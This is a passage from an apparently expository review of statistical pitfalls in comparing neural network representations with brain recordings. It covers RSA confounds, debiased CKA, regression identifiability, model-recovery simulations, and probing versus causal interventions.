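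In the passage example, a nuisance table that records whether two sentences share a passage correlates at 0.71 with each system's table. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.71², which is zero apart from rounding, so controlling for the nuisance table removes the whole correlation between the systems' tables.

The result is much worse if the nuisance table has the wrong shape. Suppose participants read the four passages in succession, and the researcher measures time lag as the number of sentences between two presentations. This table rises steadily across the session, but the effect is a single step at the edge of a passage, so the partial correlation is still 0.41. Using several tables, such as passage membership and lag, is safer than using one.

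Excluding pairs and regressing out tables can both over-control, because they also remove the agreement that comes from similar content. Researchers can avoid the choice by designing the experiment differently. In *An event map of memory space in the hippocampus*, participants learned the locations of objects along a route through a virtual city. Before and after learning, the researchers measured the similarity of brain patterns in a separate task that showed the objects. The objects appeared in the same random order with the same timing both times, so order and timing could not explain a change in similarity.

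### Significance tests for distance tables

The usual significance test for RSA shuffles the stimulus labels of one table many times and recomputes the correlation each time. In the passage example, free shuffling breaks up the passages in one table but not the other, so the shuffled correlations are centred near zero and the real value of 0.5 looks highly significant.

A block permutation test that shuffles whole passages keeps the passage effect in every shuffled table. The shuffled correlations are then also about 0.5, so the real value no longer stands out. The test also preserves the effects of sentence position. But four passages have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value can't be below about 0.04. Shuffling the sentences within each passage as well gives about 8 million orders, but the test then no longer controls for sentence position. In both versions, the correlation itself stays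 at 0.5 and can still mislead a reader.

Confidence intervals shouldn't treat the 120 distances as independent, even without autocorrelation, because they come from only 16 sentences. Schütt and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the stimuli with replacement and recomputes the result. If sentences come in passages, the researcher should resample whole passages.

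Schütt and colleagues also cover versions of RSA that fit weights to a network's features. They evaluate these versions, which do need test data, on stimuli and participants that they did not use for fitting. The train-test split then matters as much as it does for an encoding model.

### Centered kernel alignment with few samples

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA but uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each feature's mean, the researcher computes the dot product between every pair of stimuli, which gives a table K for one system and L for the other. CKA is then

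CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all the entries, including the diagonal, which holds each stimulus's dot product with itself. With few stimuli and many features, random patterns are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal entries are much larger than the others. This is true of both tables, so they look alike even if the systems are unrelated.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data with N stimuli and with P₁ and P₂ features in the two systems. It simplifies to

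CKA ≈ √( P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) × P₂/(P₂ + N + 1) )

For 243 sentences, 1,600 network units and 10,000 voxels, this is 0.92, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

Murphy and colleagues also compared two vision networks with real fMRI recordings from three people who saw 720 images. Shuffling the brain data so that responses no longer matched their images lowered CKA only slightly. With recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, shuffling didn't change CKA.

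A debiased version of CKA removes the contribution of the diagonal. It was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI data. The correction is particularly important when comparing brain regions of different sizes. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area had 112. For random data and a very large network layer, the formula gives an uncorrected CKA of 0.76 for the visual cortex and 0.37 for the face area, so the visual cortex would look about twice as similar to the network only because it has more voxels.

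Debiasing doesn't remove similarities between different stimuli, such as sentences from the same passage. These similarities also remain in RSA, even though it leaves out the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself.

CKA can also be high because two networks receive the same inputs. If two images have similar pixels, their activations in an early layer will probably be similar too, even in a random network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the table of input similarities as a nuisance and regresses it out of both networks' similarity tables.

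| Networks compared (first layer) | CKA | CKA after removing input similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks with random noise added to their weights | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| A trained network and a version with further training on similar images | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the random networks looked more alike than the related ones. This example used only 20 images and the ordinary CKA formula, so the large number of features may also have raised the scores.

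In a larger test, Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either 28% of the trained pairs or none, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. The corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block onwards, both versions identified almost none.

### Confounds in image sets

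The stimuli can make two systems' tables similar even when the recordings are noise-free and the measure is corrected. Suppose one system recognises objects by outline and the other by background. In a set of photographs, animals tend to have rounded outlines and green backgrounds, while vehicles have angular outlines and grey backgrounds. Both systems then have small distances between two animals and large distances between an animal and a vehicle. If we replace the four passages in the earlier example with four kinds of object, the tables again correlate at 0.5.

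*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports simulations in which two systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways still had high RSA scores when the images contained second-order confounds. With such confounds, images that are similar in one feature also tend to be similar in another, so the distances based on each feature are correlated. The researchers argue that current datasets probably contain these confounds, which could explain how a network can match the visual cortex well in RSA yet fail to reproduce most results from psychological experiments on vision. In a related preprint, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues say that RSA has led to contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with neural networks.

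The simulations show that two systems can get a high score without classifying objects the same way, but not how often this happens in real studies. To find out, researchers have to change the images. A photograph of a car on grass would separate the two systems in the example, because one would place it near the vehicles and the other near the animals. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a review of such comparisons, similarly suggests looking for stimuli on which models disagree. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) instead compares patterns of scores across brain regions.

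RSA can also miss a difference between two systems if they differ in a feature that accounts for little of the variance in their activations. *Representation Biases* describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The features were equally important for its task, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variance in its activations. Suppose the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard one for 10%, and the two are independent. If a second network represents only the easy feature, its table of squared distances would correlate at about 0.99 with the first network's.

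Competing dissimilarity matrices, built from other features, can test some alternative explanations for a match. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the brain activity of eight people viewing photographs with a language model's vectors for captions of those photographs. The full-caption vectors matched brain activity better than lists of the objects in each photograph did, and better than averages of the vectors for the captions' individual words. Doerig and colleagues concluded that the match depends on how the model combines the words of a caption.

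Word order seems to contribute little, because scrambled captions had nearly the same vectors as the originals and matched the brain about equally well. The comparison with averaged words is less decisive than it looks, because plain RSA can't reweight features. A baseline can contain the relevant information and still score poorly if other features dominate its distances.

### Are the correlations specific to human language?

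*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) defends the match between language models and the brain against several objections, using the 243-sentence part of Pereira2018. Most of the evidence comes from ridge regression, but the study also applies debiased CKA and another comparison of distance tables to the best-scoring model.

Parra first reduced each participant's brain data to 50 principal components, the combinations of voxels that account for the most variance. The scores persisted, so the large number of voxels doesn't explain them. But the reduction doesn't remove nuisance variables, because a slow fluctuation shared by many voxels has a large variance and is likely to be among the components kept.

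Parra also tested three networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They scored at most 0.03 relative to the noise ceiling, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text. This is good evidence that neither the architecture nor the number of features is enough for a high score.

The protein model control is weaker evidence against leakage. A model gains from a shuffled split only if it has similar activations for sentences from the same passage. A protein model probably doesn't, so it would score poorly even if leakage produced the text models' entire score. Parra describes five 80/20 splits of the sentences but doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage stayed together.

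The study has no baseline for sentence position, sentence length or word rate. Parra set the models' positional encodings to zero, which lowered scores by up to 0.4, and took this as evidence that the match depends on sentence structure. However, the models were trained with these encodings, so removing them may disrupt everything the models compute, including word meanings. Scores would also drop if the encodings helped the regression predict a nuisance such as sentence length.

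Parra's later comparison of English with code guarded better against leakage by keeping the sentences of a passage together, and English still had the advantage.

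## From a controlled score to a claim about computation

An encoding model or a probe may still score well after the researcher holds out whole passages and compares it with nuisance baselines. The researcher needs four premises to conclude from that score that the network computes something, or that it shares a computation with the brain.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The score holds on independent data | A contiguous or grouped split |
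| Named nuisance variables don't explain the score | Nuisance baselines, and stimuli that separate the nuisance from the process |
| No rival representation would score as well | Simulations with a known answer, and tests on which the rivals disagree |
| The system uses the represented variable | Experiments that change the system |

Splits and baselines can support the premises about independent data and named nuisances, but not the other two. The rival may be a representation nobody has thought of, in which case no baseline would include it. Fitting a regression or a probe also leaves the network and the brain unchanged, so it can't show how either would behave without the represented variable.

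Even if all four premises hold, the network and the brain may not share a computation. Suppose both track and use the number of open brackets in a string. One might keep a counter, while the other keeps an ordered list of the open brackets. They would represent the same variable but compute it differently, and only the list would help close brackets of several types in the right order.

### When a different representation predicts equally well

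Linear regression can't distinguish certain representations at all. Suppose one network has a unit for the topic of a sentence, t, and a unit for its position, p, while another has the units t + p and t − p. Half the sum of the second network's units is t, and half their difference is p, so an unpenalised regression gives the same predictions for both networks. In general, if one network's activations are X and another's are XA, where A is an invertible matrix, then

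Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w)

Any prediction that can be made from one network can therefore also be made from the other. A stricter train-test split can't distinguish the two networks, because their predictions also agree on new stimuli.

With a ridge penalty, two networks with the same information can get different scores, partly because one represents a signal more strongly than the other. In the earlier example with 300 sentences and λ = 3,000, a standardised feature kept 9% of its weight. With ten times the amplitude, it would keep 91%. A smaller λ would shrink the weak feature's weight less, but it would also let in more noise from the other features.

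In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue that research on these scores has largely rediscovered general properties of linear regression. They start from a case in which the most predictive networks contradicted key properties of the neural circuit. In their view, the field never defined what makes a good model of the brain, but adopted predictivity as a substitute and then overfitted to it. The paper is an opinion piece, and one failure doesn't show how often high scores are misleading.

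To measure how often the wrong model scores highest, researchers need data from a known source. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, generated such data with 20 vision networks, using a task in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the odd one out. They first fitted a matrix of weights for each network to about 4.5 million human choices. The matrix multiplies the network's activations, and dot products between the results measure how similar the images are. The most likely odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair. They also made each network's choices as random as people's choices, which match the majority choice 67.8% of the time.

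Next, Avitan and Golan used one network to generate artificial choices, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked which one best predicted the choices for held-out images. They did this 30 times with each network as the generator, giving 600 simulated experiments per dataset size. Guessing would identify the generating network 5% of the time.

| Choices used for fitting | Right network identified |
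|---|---|
| A few thousand | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

The test images were new and the simulated choices had no autocorrelated noise, so leakage can't explain the errors. With 30 networks instead of 20, recovery levelled off near 70%. Identifying only the kind of training (with labels, without labels, or on image-text pairs) succeeded 73.7% of the time.

The errors were systematic, with one network, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, often winning on data from other networks. As an extreme case, suppose it always wins on its own data and on a fifth of the data from each of the other 19 networks, and there are no other errors. Recovery is then 81% overall, but when CLIP wins, it is the true source only 21% of the time.

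Limiting every network to 500 components did not improve recovery, so unequal numbers of weights weren't the cause. Networks were harder to identify if fitting them to the human choices had greatly changed the distances between images. This is probably because such a network has to relearn a large change from the simulated data, while a rival that already resembles the human pattern needs a smaller one. Networks were also harder to identify if their fitted activations varied along many dimensions.

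Fitting fewer weights made the right network easier to identify but gave worse predictions of real human choices. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the human data, and none was significantly better than the rest. A researcher who cares only about accuracy would choose the most flexible fit, which is the worst for telling the networks apart.

Avitan and Golan caution that these percentages depend on the set of networks and may not carry over to brain recordings. Real studies are harder in one respect, because the true model isn't among the candidates. The best-scoring network is at most the closest of several wrong models.

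Results from monkeys' visual cortex suggest that brain data have a similar problem. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), networks with very different designs had nearly equal regression scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method for changing a network's internal features while holding its outputs fixed. The researchers applied it to the top network on Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural recordings. They moved its score between 0.618 and 0.719, a wider range than the 0.075 that separated the trained networks they compared. Two networks can therefore have different scores even if they produce the same outputs. The researchers steered the network towards these extremes on purpose, so ordinary training may not produce such large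 shifts.

The stimuli can also provide a rival explanation. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used recordings from monkeys that saw objects on random backgrounds. They gave four networks either the image the monkey saw or the same object in the same pose on a different background. On 168 held-out pairs, changing the background cut the scores by more than half. Much of a score that researchers interpret as measuring object recognition therefore comes from the background. The monkeys saw the backgrounds too, so the network and the brain may represent them similarly, but that similarity isn't evidence about how either recognises objects.

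Cloos, Cueva and colleagues (2024) optimised artificial data to resemble neural activity from five experiments on nonhuman primates. The optimised data could score high on linear regression and centered kernel alignment without encoding the task-relevant variables.

### Patterns across brain regions

One way to rule out rivals is to test a network on its relation to many brain regions at once. *Only Brains Align with Brains* first compared 47 vision networks with one brain region at a time, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. A network counted as equivalent to the best one for a region if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. Most regions had several equivalent networks, with different designs and training.

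With linear regression, the best networks predicted a person's activity in almost every brain region at least as well as another person's activity did. This is a fairly weak benchmark because the other person's recording is noisy. The average recording of the other nine people is a substantially stronger benchmark.

The researchers then looked at the whole list of scores. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex (V1) should predict another person's V1 well and more distant regions less well. The list of scores across regions is V1's alignment pattern. A layer of a network has such a pattern too, and the correlation between the two patterns measures how well the layer reproduces V1's relation to the rest of the visual cortex. In this invented example, both networks score 0.70 on V1:

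| Source of the prediction | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| Network A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.83 |

Network B predicts every region about equally well, so it probably contains a broad mixture of visual features, some of which the regression can use to predict V1.

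In the real data, the patterns were consistent across people, but no network's pattern matched the brain's as well as people's patterns matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores, yet they reproduced the patterns of most regions poorly. Requiring a network to match the best one on both score and pattern left far fewer candidates for most regions.

Equal scores on one region therefore hid differences between the networks. But the networks that remain don't necessarily work like the brain. An alignment pattern is made up of the same kind of score, so a visual confound that affects some regions more than others could also produce a matching pattern.

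### Decodable variables and the variables a network uses

To find out whether a system uses a variable, researchers have to change or remove the variable and see how the system's behaviour changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets. In the string ( { } ), the first closing bracket must be curly because the curly bracket was the last to open. The main version of the task has 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks almost always chose the right closing bracket, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

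Probes could recover the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. The networks' attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, also showed a clear pattern. At a closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

Sharma and colleagues then interfered with each of these signals. The accuracy below is for bracket pairs at least ten positions apart, and the depth and attention results come from harder versions of the task.

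| Change to the network | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the directions that encode depth | None |
| Remove a few directions that encode distance | Close to none |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | Down 96.7 percentage points |
| Block attention to a random token | Down 1.4 percentage points |

Removing depth had no effect, although a probe could predict it with a correlation of 0.67. To locate the important step, Sharma and colleagues also copied activations from a run on an intact string into a run on a corrupted one. This restored all of the correct answers when the activations came from after the second layer's attention step, but none when they came from before it.

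The networks may still use depth and distance to find the matching bracket. A network may hold a second copy of a variable in directions that the probe doesn't use. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the calculation of the attention weights and found that it uses the depth and distance directions.

The same pattern appeared in a small test where networks had to match a verb to its subject in a sentence. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. All the networks had two layers with one attention head each, and both tasks depend on finding a single earlier token. Networks might rely more on the information that probes find when a task combines several variables.

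Editing the text, as Klein did with restaurant reviews, can show what a probe responds to but not what the network uses. For the brain, the equivalent of blocking attention would be changing neural activity directly. fMRI and MEG only record activity, so an encoding study based on them can't show what the brain uses.

### Training a network to predict the brain poorly

Researchers can still test whether the network uses the features that predict brain activity. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama on texts that people had read in a scanner, either a Harry Potter chapter or 11 autobiographical stories. The training aimed to keep each network good at predicting words while making brain activity hard to predict from its activations. To make brain activity harder to predict, they trained an extra output layer to predict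 the scans while changing the rest of the network in the direction that made those predictions worse. A control network had the same training with the scans in random order, so they no longer matched the text.

Merlin and Toneva then used probes on more than 200 datasets to measure how much information the activations contained about grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Overall, the networks that predicted the brain poorly did worse than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama, but not quite for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). For GPT-2 with the stories, training had reduced brain prediction less, and the results were inconsistent. The differences within single areas, such as grammar or meaning, weren't significant when averaged over all the networks and texts.

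They also fine-tuned networks to predict brain activity better. These networks beat the controls in every setting, but in some settings the original networks did better than the fine-tuned ones.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence in language models. Their results suggest that the features that predict brain activity overlap with those that carry linguistic information. But the comparison included only altered networks that predicted words about as well as the controls. These networks had lost information that probes can decode, and that information didn't seem necessary for predicting words.

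The control also does not rule out an effect of nuisance variables. Real scans are related to word rate and position, so a network trained to remove information about brain activity may discard information about both, along with some linguistic information. Training the control network on scans in random order does not encourage this. Training another network to remove information about word rate and position instead of brain activity would show how much of the difference these variables explain.

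### L-PACT and its four gates

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, May 2026) combines several kinds of evidence into a single procedure called L-PACT. It applies the procedure to Brain Treebank, Podcast ECoG and MEG-MASC, the three recordings covered by Jia's matched controls, discussed earlier. Under L-PACT, a language model must pass four gates to count as aligned with the brain.

| Gate | Requirement |
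|---|---|
| Predictive | Predict held-out recordings better than nuisance features and the best matched control |
| Relational | Reproduce the brain's pattern of relations between recording sites better than the best control |
| Mechanism stripping | Lose accuracy mainly for the matching brain signal after the removal of one component, such as surprisal |
| Reliability | Come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings |

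The reliability gate resembles the standard in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) that a model should be as similar to a brain as brains are to each other. A model has to pass every gate, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any gate, and Jia classifies all of them as explained by the controls. He notes that looser criteria would have produced many positive results. For example, 196 of 414 predictive comparisons (47%) beat the nuisance features, and 1,224 of 2,304 relational comparisons (53%) showed a positive similarity. But random variation around zero would produce about the same percentages, so these results provide little evidence of a match for the controls to explain.

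Such a negative result is informative only if the procedure can detect a real match. An artificial signal in simulated data passed all four gates. Jia also replaced the language model with a brain recording. In Brain Treebank, recordings from one run reproduced the relational pattern of another run in 744 of 864 comparisons. In Podcast ECoG, one person's recordings failed the relational gate when used to model another person's, so a language model's failure there means little.

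The positive controls cover only part of the procedure. Jia did not put brain recordings through the predictive or mechanism-stripping gates, so only the artificial signal passed all four gates. Brain recordings did pass the relational gate in Brain Treebank, but that dataset supplies 6 of the 146 final comparisons, while MEG-MASC supplies 134.

Requiring a model to pass all four gates makes a false negative more likely. If a model that really resembled the brain had an independent 80% chance of passing each gate, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. But the gates aren't independent. Jia records that all 4,320 comparisons at the mechanism-stripping gate failed because no model had passed the predictive gate.

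Mechanism stripping removes a component from the features that enter the regression, so it can only show whether the regression depends on that component, not whether the network or the brain uses it. Jia acknowledges this limit and the risk that strict controls absorb real linguistic variance. He also limits his verdict to the six models he analyzed, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. L-PACT is a single-author preprint with too little power to refute a strong claim, so its main contribution so far is a list of requirements for making one.

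### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Many uses of prediction scores don't require the model and the brain to share a mechanism. *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes a tool, which only has to predict brain activity, from a model of how the brain works, and accepts that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a tool. For example, a brain-computer interface needs accurate predictions, regardless of how they are produced.

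A common score also lets researchers compare very different models. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) attributes the method's spread to the finding that trained networks predict responses in the visual cortex better than hand-designed models do. Researchers have since applied the method to hearing and language. The finding showed them which class of models to study, and it would be true even if those networks worked quite differently from the brain.

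Ranking models by their scores is also enough to reveal an unwelcome trend and to show whether a change in training reverses it. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) compared 135 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, had become worse at predicting neurons in the monkey visual cortex. Training networks to represent objects more as people do partly reversed the decline.

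An encoding model that generalises to new stimuli can also save scanner time. It can predict responses to millions of sentences, far more than anyone could read in a scanner, and the researcher can then test the most interesting ones. Tuckute and colleagues used language models to find sentences that drive or suppress activity in the human language network. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses encoding models to design images for the visual cortex. If such a stimulus has the predicted effect, the encoding model has passed a harder test than predicting more data of the same kind.

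But a good score on existing data doesn't guarantee success in these experiments. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in a conference abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, that networks that accurately predict the responses of visual neurons differ greatly in how well their generated images control those neurons. A researcher who wants to control brain activity should therefore compare networks directly on how well they control it.

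Some researchers defend prediction as evidence about mechanism. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) starts from the idea that a good mechanistic model should predict the activity of a typical animal's neurons. It replaces the usual flexible regression with the kind of mapping that converts one animal's responses into another's, and requires this mapping to work from network to brain and from brain to network. This rules out a network that predicts the brain only because it contains many unrelated features, since the brain couldn't predict those features in return. How many other networks it rules out depends on how much animals differ. If one animal's neurons represent t and p and another's represent t + p and t − p, the mapping has to allow for that difference, so it can't distinguish two networks that differ in the same way.
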